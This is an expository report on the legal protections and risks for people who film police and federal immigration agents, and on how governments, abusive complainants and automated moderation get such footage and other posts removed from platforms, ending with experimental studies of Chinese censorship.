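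Federal agents have still more protection. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue a federal officer for damages over retaliation for speech. They can sometimes sue the government itself for assault or false arrest. Justin Pulliam, a Texas journalist, could sue because the officers who arrested him and took his equipment while he was filming them were county deputies. McCudden reported in a Tracker newsletter that Pulliam won more than $75,000 in March 2026, over four years after the arrest. Someone who films ICE will usually have to ask for an injunction instead of damages, which is a court order that restrains what agents do in future.

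### Searching a phone

Police who arrest someone may normally search whatever the person is carrying, to find weapons and prevent the destruction of evidence. In 2009 San Diego police arrested David Riley, looked through his phone without a warrant and found material that helped link him to a shooting. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officers generally need a warrant to search a phone's contents. The Court reasoned that data cannot injure an officer, and that police can prevent remote deletion by switching the phone off or putting it in a bag that blocks radio signals. It also reasoned that a phone holds far more of a person's private life than a wallet.

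In its guide *Recording and Documenting Police and Federal Agents* (2026), the ACLU applies these rules to people who film. An officer needs a warrant to take the phone of someone who is not under arrest. After an arrest the officer may take it but still needs a warrant to search it, and the government may never delete its photographs or videos. In an emergency, courts let officers hold a phone while they apply for a warrant if they have good reason to think evidence on it would otherwise disappear.

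*Riley* therefore protects the contents of a phone better than it protects the owner's use of it. If police return a witness's phone unread after two weeks, she has kept her privacy, but nobody has seen her video in the meantime. A warrant does not remove this problem. In January 2026, federal agents investigating a leak used a warrant to take a phone, two laptops and a smartwatch from the home of Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson. They did not charge her with a crime, but the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that the seizure immediately disrupted her work.

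The rule is weakest at the border, where officers may search travellers for contraband without a warrant. Courts disagree about whether this power extends to the data on a phone. Reason reports that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another DHS agency, searched electronic devices a record 14,899 times from April to June 2026, or about 164 times a day. CBP processes more than a million travellers on a typical day, so it searches the devices of very few. The burden of these searches depends on whom CBP picks, which can't be determined from the total.

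### Officials who call filming violence

DHS officials have described filming as a threat in itself. In June 2025, an internal DHS bulletin listed using cameras, taking notes and livestreaming among suspicious activities and tactics of unrest. In July, Kristi Noem, then DHS secretary, counted "videotaping them where they're at" as violence against agents. Her spokeswoman called posting videos of agents "doxing", which usually means publishing private details so that others can harass someone.

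Officers have reason to worry about their safety. Someone who learns an agent's home address could threaten the agent's family, and someone who follows agents closely by car may block them or cause a crash. Federal law already makes it a crime to publish certain officials' home addresses or phone numbers with intent to threaten them, but it does not cover a face that anyone on the street could see. Obstruction depends on what a person does, such as standing in front of a vehicle, whether or not they have a phone.

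France and Turkey tried to restrict such images more directly. In November 2020, French deputies voted for a penalty of up to a year in prison for publishing an officer's face with intent to harm the officer. Days later, a video showed Paris police beating the music producer Michel Zecler and contradicted the officers' account that he had attacked them. Large protests followed. Parliament rewrote the clause, and the Constitutional Council struck it down in May 2021 because it was too vague.

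Turkey's national police chief instead issued an administrative circular in April 2021 that cited officers' privacy and told officers to stop people from recording them at protests. Two months later, Istanbul police pinned the photographer Bülent Kılıç to the ground and detained him as he covered a Pride march. The country's highest administrative court suspended the circular late that year, so police could apply it for months, whereas French officials had to defend their clause before it took effect.

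It is less clear what American agents have orders to do. In November 2025 the ACLU asked DHS and three of its agencies for their policies on people who film, including when agents may arrest, track or use force against them. Agencies normally have 20 working days to answer such requests. ICE asked the ACLU to narrow its request, which it did, but it received no records. US Citizenship and Immigration Services said the matter was outside its responsibilities. The ACLU sued on 10 June 2026. Written orders could help plaintiffs show that agents were following a policy rather than losing their tempers.

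### Three shootings in Minneapolis

In December 2025 the government began sending thousands of agents to the Minneapolis area in what it called Operation Metro Surge. Agents there shot three people in January 2026, killing two, and video later contradicted at least part of the official account of each shooting.

ICE agent Jonathan Ross killed Renee Good in her car on 7 January. President Trump claimed she "ran over" the agent. Within a day, the Minnesota Star Tribune published *Bystander videos contradict Trump claim that Good ‘ran over’ ICE agent* (2026). Reuters' *New video of Renee Good's fatal encounter with ICE agent in Minneapolis* found that Ross fired the first of three shots as the car moved past him.

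The footage did not settle the dispute. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *New video shows shooting from ICE agent’s perspective* (2026) reported that after a news site published video from Ross's own phone, DHS said it supported the claim that Good had "weaponized her vehicle". A video analyst writing in Quillette (2026) described another clip, filmed from about 200 feet away, in which the car appears to push Ross slightly, and argued that no single video showed the whole event. The videos are strong evidence that Good did not run Ross over, but weaker evidence about what he could reasonably have feared at that moment.

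The evidence about Alex Pretti, an intensive-care nurse whom Border Patrol agents killed on 24 January, is clearer. CBS News reports that DHS claimed two hours later that he had approached officers with a handgun and "violently resisted" when they tried to disarm him. Bystander video shows him holding a phone. Officials also questioned his right to carry a concealed weapon, but that is separate from whether he was holding one. Vinick, Looft and colleagues (2026), in *A minute-by-minute timeline of the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti*, verified videos from five bystanders for ABC News and found no support for Noem's statement that he attacked officers. Complaints also contain errors, as the ACLU's lawsuit wrongly attributes his killing to an ICE agent.

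In the second incident, on 14 January, an agent shot Julio Sosa-Celis. Federal officials accused him and Alfredo Aljorna, both Venezuelan, of attacking an agent with a snow shovel before the shooting. Prosecutors charged both men and dropped the charges weeks later. Axios' *New video contradicts ICE's original story about North Minneapolis shooting* (2026) reports that footage released in April contradicted the accusation. The New York Times found that authorities had been able to see the footage within hours.

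| Person shot | Official claim | What video showed | When the public saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renee Good | She ran over the agent | The agent fired first as the car moved past him | Within a day |
| Julio Sosa-Celis | He and his roommate attacked an agent with a snow shovel | Footage contradicted the attack | After nearly 12 weeks |
| Alex Pretti | He approached officers with a handgun | He had a phone in his hand | Within a day |

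The video that the authorities could see first took the longest to reach the public. Bystanders published theirs the same day, while people were still forming opinions about the deaths. Three shootings are too few to establish a rule, and investigators sometimes have good reason to withhold evidence before a trial. But in this case the delay left a false accusation against a man whom an agent had shot uncorrected for weeks.

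### Injunctions that did not last

Observers in several cities won orders restraining federal agents, but the orders did not last long.

| City | Order by the trial judge | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Injunction, 2025 | The government's appeal was pending in June 2026 |
| Chicago | Injunction, 2025 | The appeals court vacated it in March 2026, after the plaintiffs moved to drop their suit |
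| Minneapolis | Injunction, 16 January 2026 | The appeals court suspended it within days, and the trial judge dissolved it in April |
| Portland, Oregon | Injunction, 2026 | The appeals court vacated it on 10 November 2026 |

In Minneapolis, Tincher and five others sued on behalf of everyone who recorded, observed or protested against the operation. The judge barred agents from retaliating against or pepper-spraying peaceful, unobstructive protesters, and from stopping drivers without reasonable suspicion that they were forcibly obstructing agents. The government argued that the order hampered lawful work. In *Tincher v. Noem* (2026), the Eighth Circuit suspended the order pending appeal, two days after Pretti's death.

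The appeals judges reasoned that the group was so varied that the order amounted to a universal injunction, which the Supreme Court had forbidden in 2025. They also found parts of the order too vague, because an order not to retaliate merely tells agents to obey the law. They had watched the same videos as the trial judge and saw a "fast-changing mix of peaceful and obstructive conduct", with people blocking vehicles and then rejoining those who were only filming, so the video evidence helped the government. Judge Gruender dissented in part and would have kept the ban on pepper spray, because he thought trained agents could understand it.

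The injunction was in force for five days of the ten-week operation. After the White House announced in February that the operation was over, the plaintiffs asked the judge to dissolve the order. The government opposed the request, suspecting that they were trying to avoid a ruling on appeal. In *Tincher v. Mullin* (2026), Judge Katherine Menendez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota agreed with the plaintiffs that the order had become moot because it covered only that operation.

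Plaintiffs in Chicago also moved to dismiss their own case as the operation there wound down, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday, which said the case was headed for a sceptical appeals court. In Springfield, Ohio, an observer sued seven agents. Mobley (2026), in *Judge dismisses lawsuit filed by Springfield ICE observer against seven agents*, reports that the judge found the court lacked jurisdiction because six of the agents had left and there was no evidence of continuing harassment.

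A court can restrain future conduct only if the plaintiff is likely to suffer it again. Agents who arrive for a few weeks may therefore be gone before a judge can rule, and *Egbert* prevents the people they harmed from suing them for damages over retaliation. None of these rulings denied the right to film, but they left few ways to enforce it against federal agents on a short deployment.

In the Portland case, *Dickinson v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit considered whether agents had retaliated against five peaceful protesters and journalists who were exposed to tear gas or pepper balls outside an ICE building. The majority found no evidence that agents had targeted them for their speech, and called them "unfortunate collateral casualties" of efforts to control a sometimes violent crowd. Some demonstrators had thrown bricks, attacked agents and smashed security cameras. The court held that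 agents may use non-lethal force to clear a crowd without waiting for an imminent threat of physical harm. It also threw out an order to put more conspicuous identifying marks on agents' uniforms. Judge de Alba would have kept a ban on firing munitions at people's heads, necks or torsos except where deadly force was justified.

Tear gas, like a national blackout, makes motive hard to prove because it affects people indiscriminately. The gas reaches the person filming and the person throwing bricks alike, so a court cannot compare how agents treated the two.

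### The Lattarulo ruling

Andrew Lattarulo, a Massachusetts immigration lawyer who criticises federal policy on a popular Instagram account, could make such a comparison. His case concerns retaliation for speech and not for filming, but it shows what kind of evidence can persuade a judge. Rahman (2026), in *Judge Blocks ICE From Searching Immigration Lawyer’s Phone*, gives the sequence:

1. On 8 September 2025, investigators notified his law firm that they would inspect its employment records.
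2. On 25 September they sent a notice of suspect documents. Their own policy generally gives employers ten business days to respond.
3. On 27 September his partner, Audai Cote, flew home to Boston from a weekend trip they had taken together, and nobody stopped him.
4. On 28 September agents met Lattarulo as he left his plane, took his phone without a warrant and copied its contents. They returned it eight days later.

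The government said it was investigating whether the firm employed people without permission to work. Judge Allison Burroughs noted that Cote had at least as much access to the employment records as Lattarulo but had not spoken publicly about immigrants' rights, and that agents had acted three days into the ten-day period. In November 2026 she found that Lattarulo would probably succeed in showing that agents would not have searched him if not for his speech. Comparing him with Cote resembles the method King and colleagues used to study Chinese censors, inferring motive from what the censors left alone.

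The finding is preliminary, and the government told the court it had further evidence that it could not disclose during an investigation. Burroughs did not decide whether the search itself was unconstitutional. More than a year after the seizure, she barred officials from reading the copied data but refused to order its destruction, so the government still holds a copy of Lattarulo's phone.

### Counting seizures

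In autumn 2026, the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker listed eight recent or recently updated cases in which officials searched or took journalists' equipment. It records the date, place and legal outcome of each case. Four happened in 2026 and four between 2021 and 2023. In three of the older cases, the journalist had since sued. The eight cases ranged from a broken camera flash at a protest to an FBI raid on a journalist's home, so their number is a poor measure of how much evidence was lost.

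Other totals combine seizures with different kinds of interference. The Tracker counted more than 75 journalists at protests in Los Angeles in June 2025 whom officers arrested, assaulted or tear-gassed, or whose equipment they searched or seized. Its count of arrested journalists fell from 50 in 2024 to 32 in 2025, according to The Dissenter's *Most Press Arrests In 2025 Resulted In Zero Criminal Charges*. The fall does not show that filming became safer, because officers can tear-gas a photographer without arresting anyone. Most of those arrested in 2025 never faced charges, so no criminal court had to decide whether their arrests were justified.

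### What lawsuits leave out

A lawsuit needs a plaintiff with a lawyer, time and little to lose by appearing in public. Undocumented immigrants may have the most to report about ICE, but they would risk deportation by suing it. People who do sue may be represented by a group such as the ACLU, which has reason to choose clients who were plainly peaceful. Court records may also include little of the officers' side, because many cases end before agents testify. Judges in the Minneapolis and Portland cases ruled on early evidence, without a trial.

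The records also do not show how often people film without any trouble, so nobody can use them to calculate the risk of filming an officer. Press databases track journalists and leave out bystanders, who made the most important videos in Minneapolis.

Suppression leaves the fewest records when people are too frightened to film. According to the ACLU's complaint, a married couple followed an ICE vehicle from their church in Minneapolis in December 2025. In a car park, four vehicles boxed them in and agents pointed semiautomatic weapons at them. They wanted to film but were too frightened. Their account is on record because they became plaintiffs in the Tincher case, but there is no video of the encounter.

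## Platform records and audits of takedowns

A witness who films a shooting and keeps the phone still needs somewhere to publish the video. Usually that is a platform such as Instagram, YouTube or X, which can remove a post in one country or everywhere. An officer who wipes a phone seldom leaves a record, but platforms keep records of what they remove and publish some of them. Outsiders can learn from these how many posts were removed, but seldom whether a particular removal was justified.

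### Four routes to removal

| Route | Who starts it | Why the platform acts | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government request | A ministry, regulator or police force | It may face liability, prosecution of its staff or a block | Company transparency reports, and the Lumen database if the company shares the request |
| Legal or copyright notice | A court, or anyone who claims to own the material | It may become liable if the post stays up | The same |
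| Abusive reporting | Opponents of the person posting, or people they pay | The complaints look genuine | Usually none, because the removal looks like ordinary enforcement |
| Automated moderation | The platform's own software | The software classes a post or account as a violation | Company enforcement reports and the EU's moderation database |

Companies' own transparency reports consist mostly of totals. Lumen, a Harvard University project, collects copies of takedown notices, so readers can sometimes see what somebody asked for and why the platform agreed. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges platforms to give users a reason for each restriction and to send a copy to the European Commission for its database. Each entry gives the ground for the decision and whether software played a part, but leaves out the post itself. Researchers can therefore count removals for terrorist content, but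 they cannot check whether a removed video was really a recording of an airstrike.

The act also requires large platforms to publish summary reports. In its Facebook report for the first half of 2025, Meta (2025) warned that it could not always separate Facebook's figures from those of its other services.

### Government requests and court orders in India

Indian law gives platforms "safe harbour", meaning they are not liable for what their users post. Under section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act, a platform loses this protection if it ignores an official notice that a post is unlawful. The News Minute's *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* explains that since 2024 police and other agencies have been able to send such notices through a government portal called Sahyog. Since 20 February 2026 platforms have had three hours to act on them, down from 24 to 36 hours. Newslaundry's *Takedown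 orders surge on Meta amid crackdown on posts mocking Modi* (2026) argues that companies no longer have time to check whether a post is illegal.

Another Indian blocking power, section 69A, requires officials to give reasons and show that an order is necessary and proportionate. The Supreme Court upheld it on that basis. The legal group SFLC.in argues that Sahyog lets officials avoid these requirements. But section 69A orders are confidential, so this process is hardly open either.

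Meta restricted about 41,400 items in India between July and December 2025, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. According to the *India* page of Meta's transparency report, more than 9,000 of these restrictions followed directions from two ministries and the national cybercrime centre. More than 22,000 followed court orders, submitted by local police, against AI-generated content about local politicians. The total doesn't show how closely judges reviewed those 22,000 items or how many were satire, so it can't establish whether court orders were the better safeguard.

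A single notice can be more informative. Delhi police used section 79(3)(b) against two AI-generated videos in which the opposition Congress party showed Prime Minister Narendra Modi with the businessman Gautam Adani. Scroll.in's *Two AI videos by Congress showing PM Modi with Gautam Adani* reports that Meta told Lumen the videos broke none of its own rules. Meta restricted them because refusing would have put its safe harbour at risk and exposed its local staff to criminal penalties. The risk to staff is plausible. In the summer of 2026, police in Hyderabad registered a case against the head of Meta India over videos that allegedly showed Modi in an "abusive manner", according to The Wire, an Indian news site.

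Some of the restricted posts concerned state violence. In India, Instagram blocked a Scroll.in post reporting that most victims of pellet guns in Kashmir had received no compensation a decade after their injuries. Scroll.in posted the story again with a photograph that showed no injuries, and Instagram restricted that too, so graphic imagery is an unlikely explanation. Instagram also restricted a post by The Hindu about Insha Mushtaq, whom security forces blinded with pellets during protests in 2016.

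Notices need not identify a particular post. In April 2026 the cybercrime department of Goa's police sent a one-page complaint about an Instagram account with more than 150,000 followers, alleging that it defamed "prominent persons" such as the state's chief minister. The complaint cited no individual posts, and the account is now blocked in India. According to The Wire's summary of a report by The Hindu, Meta restricts material as soon as a Sahyog notice arrives, and even if it later agrees that the removal was unlawful, it waits for the government to order the material's return.

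Sources disagree about whether platforms have to comply. A Meta employee told Newslaundry that the notices bind the company because of the threat to safe harbour. Pranesh Prakash, a technology policy consultant, told The Hindu that Meta removes content it has no legal duty to remove. X reportedly refuses police notices when it considers a post lawful, which suggests that companies have at least some freedom to refuse.

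### Copyright notices and abusive reporting

A copyright notice puts similar pressure on a platform. When someone claims to own a video, the platform can limit its liability by removing it promptly, so it tends to do so before hearing any dispute. It may also delete an account that receives several notices. This makes copyright law useful to people who want a post removed but hold no rights to it.

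Activists in Albania may have been targeted with coordinated takedown requests. Protests began there in May 2026 against a €1.4 billion luxury development on a protected stretch of coast, and grew into a wider movement against corruption. The advocacy group Repro Uncensored claims in a press release, *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution*, that in dozens of cases platforms removed posts or disabled accounts connected to the protests. Most cases appear to involve repeated copyright complaints. Some accounts received several notices within minutes, and new profiles that activists opened after a suspension were also targeted. The group's director says one complainant admitted receiving $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down multiple accounts.

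The speed of the notices suggests coordination, and the admission, if accurate, would confirm it for at least one complainant. But protest accounts may well reuse television clips, so some complaints could be genuine. Even if a complainant was paid, the money could have come from a business rival, an official or somebody with a private grudge. Copies of the notices in Lumen would let outsiders compare the senders and check the claims of ownership.

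Impostors can also pose as the police. The Internet Freedom Foundation and SFLC.in petitioned the Delhi High Court against takedown notices that X had apparently received from Delhi police. X told the court that an impostor had sent them, and the court disposed of the petitions on 6 November 2026, according to webindia123's *Delhi HC disposes of IFF, SFLC pleas* (2026). A Chinese operation has also used forged papers against critics. Confidential notices and short deadlines make such forgeries harder to catch, because the person who wrote the post never sees the notice and the platform has little time to check with the police.

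### Automated moderation and the Syrian footage

Platforms receive far too many posts for people to read them all. Classifiers, which are programs trained to sort content into categories, decide which posts to leave up, which to remove and which to send to a human reviewer, as the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes. (Meta created the board to review its moderation decisions.)

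Facebook announced in 2017 that it was using AI to find violent extremist content. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg told US senators that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaida content the company removed, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it. York and McSherry (2026) trace this history for the digital-rights group EFF in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*. Zuckerberg's figure shows how quickly the software caught propaganda, but not how much other content it caught.

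Automated moderation also deleted footage of the Syrian war. An armed group may post a video of an execution to frighten people, and a human rights group may post the same video as evidence. A classifier that examines only images cannot tell the two posts apart. A person could look at who posted the video and why, but software often acted before any person did.

There is no reliable total for the lost Syrian footage. EFF studied the problem in 2019 with Witness, which trains people to film abuses, and Syrian Archive, which preserves videos of the war. Human Rights Watch warned in 2020 that nobody could know how much potential evidence of serious crimes was disappearing. When software deletes a video minutes after upload, there may be no other copy and nobody who remembers seeing it. Independent archives can report only the loss of videos they had already copied.

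### What an overall error rate can hide

Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts. Of these, 1,000 break the rules, 500 document abuses and the other 998,500 are ordinary. A filter wrongly removes 1% of the ordinary posts and 40% of the posts that document abuses.

1. It removes 9,985 ordinary posts by mistake.
2. It also removes 200 of the 500 posts that document abuses.
3. The wrong removals come to 10,185, or 1.02% of all posts.
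4. Had it treated the documentation like ordinary posts, it would have removed only five of those 500, and the overall rate would have been 1.00%.

If one in 2,000 posts documents an abuse and a filter wrongly removes 40% of those posts, the overall error rate rises by 0.02 percentage points. An auditor who checked 1,000 posts at random would see, on average, 0.5 posts that documented an abuse. To find the problem, the auditor would have to sample documentation separately. About 40 of every 100 such posts would be missing, but the auditor could detect this only if somebody had listed the posts before the filter ran.

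Meta's published figures have this weakness. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts wrong removals below 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram, but at about one in ten of all removals. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, puts these mistakes at more than 36.5 million posts on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months. In the example of a million posts, a platform could wrongly delete all 500 pieces of documentation and still report an error rate below 0.1%, provided it made fewer than 500 other mistakes.

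Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives slightly better figures for the first half of 2026, with about 91% of removals correct on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Averages over time also hide short spikes in wrong removals, which could fall on an election day. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of wrong removals for a "very brief period" in late 2025.

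Error rates can vary greatly between languages. York and McSherry report that, according to documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts it deleted were nonviolent, since deleting 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have removed most of the Arabic content on the platform. Most Syrians would have used Arabic to describe what they filmed.

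### Three election cases in 2026

In October 2026 Meta restricted accounts belonging to a protest movement, a president and a Senate candidate, and each time blamed errors in its systems (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*).

No Kings, a coalition that opposes President Trump, held nearly 3,000 events across the United States on 17 October to encourage early voting. Instagram suspended its account at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time for roughly 90 minutes, but organisers could not get back in until 5:33 p.m. Meta first said that unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting had triggered the suspension. A day later, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said a tool based on Anthropic's AI model Claude had triggered it by reading profiles and posts at about four times the normal rate. Stone did not say who was operating the tool, according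 to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026).

Under either explanation, the security system reacted to unusual activity, not to what No Kings had written. That rules out one kind of political bias, but such a system may still be most likely to make mistakes with political groups' accounts on the days that matter to them, because a protest movement's account is busiest during a protest and a sudden burst of activity looks like a bot's.

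Ten days later, Meta suspended Florida Senate candidate Angie Nixon's Instagram page for Latino voters while her staff were posting from a rally. *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) describes the notice, which cited Meta's rules on "account integrity" and gave her until 25 April 2027 to appeal, although the election was a week away. Nixon said the page was back an hour later.

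On 10 October the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the electoral court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. It alleged that Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts and that Meta's automatic translation had turned comments calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" into "future president". The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Bolsonaro's campaign later said Meta had treated it unfairly too.

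Meta's explanation fits the American cases fairly well. Both accounts were visible again within about 90 minutes, and a company that wanted to silence its critics would probably have chosen a less conspicuous method. Ferguson (2026), in *Why Did Meta Take Down This Democratic Candidate’s Instagram Page?*, notes that Meta gave $5 million to Trump's White House ballroom fund and $1 million to his inauguration. The donations suggest that Meta wants the president's goodwill, but they are weak evidence that anyone arranged a suspension.

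The Brazilian case is harder to judge. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors varied by candidate, which undermined Meta's claim that they were technical. But a technical fault can affect one candidate more without anyone intending it, for instance if his supporters use more words that the software misreads. To separate error from intent, an outsider would have to compare accounts that behave alike and differ only in their politics, much as King and colleagues compared what Chinese censors removed with what they left. Only Meta has the data to do this. The court required Meta to explain how its AI tool treats content about each candidate, and the prosecutor's office said the company had not fully complied.

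People can also use a platform's errors to get posts removed deliberately. If the Albanian claims are right, Meta's systems were not targeting the protests, and whoever paid the complainant relied on those systems to remove posts without checking the complaints.

### Why platforms automate

By June 2026, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company aimed to automate 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations. Some employees warned that the change was too fast and had too little oversight.

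To explain the change, Meta (2026) says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while earlier ones covered about 80 languages. It also says that in tests they stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation with over 60% fewer mistakes. Software also spares low-paid reviewers from looking at beheadings and child abuse, a benefit EFF acknowledges despite its criticism. Meta says little about money in its announcement, but 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, says the switch could save billions of dollars a year.

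These are good reasons to automate scam detection, but they provide little evidence about how automation would handle footage of abuses. Meta's tests mostly concerned fraud, impersonation and sexual solicitation, where a post's context matters less. Better models could in principle read a caption in Arabic and recognise a human rights group. Meta could show whether they do so reliably by publishing error rates for such posts.

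### Appeals, notices and what came back

| Case | What prompted a correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No Kings | An automated review, amid public complaints | Visible after about 90 minutes, full control after about four hours |
| Angie Nixon | Probably her public complaint | Back in about an hour |
| Lula's campaign | Orders from the electoral court | Meta listed 17 measures, which prosecutors found inadequate |
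| Camille Hanson's teaching business | An appeal to Meta | Final refusal after a week |
| JuneteenthNY | Questions from The New York Times | Accounts recovered |
| The Goa account | Nothing so far | Blocked in India |

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Hanson, who taught English with her husband to nearly a million followers. Meta flagged their accounts for deletion in March 2026 over alleged fraud, and an automated system rejected her appeal. The article also describes Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY. After hackers seized her accounts, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents and wrote to Meta staff without success until The New York Times intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals.

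In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta promised in March 2026 that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Hanson's experience seems inconsistent with that promise. Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. That would mean the new models did not cause those bans, but it does not justify how the company handles appeals. Journalists chose these cases because they were striking, so the cases cannot show how often appeals fail. They suggest that a public figure or a newspaper can get a faster answer than an ordinary user, and most people who film an abuse are ordinary users.

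EU law gives users more recourse, barring platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone and letting users take disputes to an independent body. *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* (Page, 2026) reports that one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, accuses Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube of withholding the evidence it needs to review suspended accounts. The right to a review does little for users if the reviewer cannot see why their accounts were suspended. Appeals Centre Europe also says the platforms routinely leave hate speech online.

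Notices to users have improved, but least in the places where governments request the most restrictions. Meta now tells most users which state authority requested a restriction, except in seven places, including India, Brazil and Hong Kong. It attributes these exceptions mainly to legal obligations. According to Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, Indian users get a generic message without a copy of the order, a case number or the name of whoever issued it. It is hard for them to challenge a decision without knowing who made it.

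Transparency reports mostly help people understand suppression after the fact. Meta's worldwide restrictions under local law fell from more than 35 million in the first half of 2025 to more than 27 million in the second, because automated blocks in Indonesia declined. Restrictions in India rose, but they were too few to affect the total. Meta's case studies are more useful. In August 2026 Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security demanded that Meta limit the spread of Threads posts about a 2025 traffic incident or risk restrictions on the platform. Meta's *Content Restrictions Case studies* (2026) explains that the company removed the topics from a list of trending subjects and left the posts up. No user lost a post, so none would have received a notice, and the public knows about the case only because Meta chose to publish it.

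Indian courts have not yet restored much either. The Karnataka High Court dismissed X's challenge to the Sahyog portal in September 2025, and X appealed. In August 2026 the Supreme Court stayed four cases about the portal in the Karnataka and Bombay High Courts, after the government asked to move them to the Supreme Court, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The Bombay court then postponed the petitions before it indefinitely, while the portal remained in use.

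Meta can correct a mistake in India quickly when someone powerful complains. In July 2026 Facebook briefly restricted a post by Modi, and the government summoned the company's executives. On 5 August Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised to a minister. The next day Arvind Kejriwal, an opposition politician and former chief minister of Delhi, said Meta had restricted his Instagram account in India and had not answered his repeated requests for an explanation.

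## Experiments on censorship and its backfire

Outsiders have no matching account to compare with Kejriwal's, but experimenters can create such comparisons. A team did so in 2013 by posting to Chinese websites. Two other studies of China examined how internet users react when a barrier to information is removed or a new one is added.

### Posting to see what disappears

Many Chinese sites automatically hold back some posts before anyone else can read them, so researchers who copy public posts never see them. If software were blocking criticism this way, King and colleagues' earlier finding that censors tolerate criticism could have been wrong. To test this, King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, opened two accounts on each of 100 social media sites and had native speakers write 1,200 posts for them about events in the news.

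Of these posts, 400 concerned four events connected with collective action: the self-immolation of a Tibetan mother whose funeral drew protesters, a village land dispute in which thousands confronted officials, a deadly clash between Uyghurs and police in Xinjiang, and a new album by the dissident artist Ai Weiwei. Another 600 concerned policies and scandals unrelated to protest, and 200 covered borderline events. Half the posts on each topic supported the government and half criticised it.

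Each account submitted two posts. One might praise the government over a protest and the other criticise it over a policy, or the reverse. The researchers chose the pair, the order and the events at random. The same assistants wrote all four kinds of post with the same keywords, so neither style nor vocabulary could easily explain a difference in treatment.

Censorship rates were 20 to 40 percentage points higher for posts about the collective-action events than for posts about policy. Whether a post supported or attacked the government made almost no difference, and posts about corruption were censored no more often than others.

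The posts in this experiment commented on events already under way, although summaries sometimes say that censors remove calls to protest. Censors also removed comments that took the government's side. Under this rule, they would remove a post blaming the police for the 24 deaths in the Xinjiang clash, along with every other comment on the clash. Censors can therefore remove evidence of state violence at protests without any instruction to hide it.

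The automatic filters were crude. They held back 40% of all the posts, and 63% of those never appeared. They seem to have looked for words such as "corruption", and so caught posts praising the government's campaign against it. Protest posts were censored at a different rate from policy posts, but almost all of that difference came from human censors. To learn more about the censors' work, King and colleagues set up their own private social media site in China. The software company's support staff advised them to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users, and from this they estimated that Chinese firms employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors in all.

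The evidence for the rule comes from only four collective-action events in a few months of 2013. King and colleagues also checked 82,280 real posts about President Xi Jinping's visit to a steamed-bun shop, which many people used to attack him. Censors removed 18% of the critical posts and 14% of the supportive ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a survey experiment with Chinese media professionals, found that criticism of the Communist Party's right to rule attracts heavier censorship than criticism of the government's performance. Both results may be right, since newspaper editors and social media censors could follow different rules.

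### Free access that few students used

China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, but people can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer abroad. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when people receive such a tool for nothing. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities. They set aside the 331 who already used circumvention tools and randomly assigned the other 1,476:

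| Group | Students |
|---|---|
| Neither access nor encouragement | 185 |
| Encouragement only | 328 |
| Free access only | 313 |
| Free access and encouragement | 650 |

Access was an 18-month subscription to a fast service that normally cost $25 a month. The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters about foreign news sites. After that, they could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition.

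Only 55% of the students who received access alone activated the circumvention tool, whereas 86% of students who won a free account with a Chinese video-streaming service activated the account within a week. Those who used the tool spent their time on sites such as Google and YouTube, and almost none read foreign news.

The newsletters changed little, but the quizzes had a lasting effect. Among encouraged students who had activated the tool, reading of the Chinese edition rose to 5.6 minutes a week during the quizzes. It stayed up for the following year, when nobody was paying them. About 23% of the encouraged students later paid to renew the service. After 18 months, they differed from students who had not been exposed to foreign news in several ways:

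| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Quizzes on seven censored news events | 0.9 more correct answers |
| Satisfaction with the government's economic performance (0–10) | 1.25 points lower |
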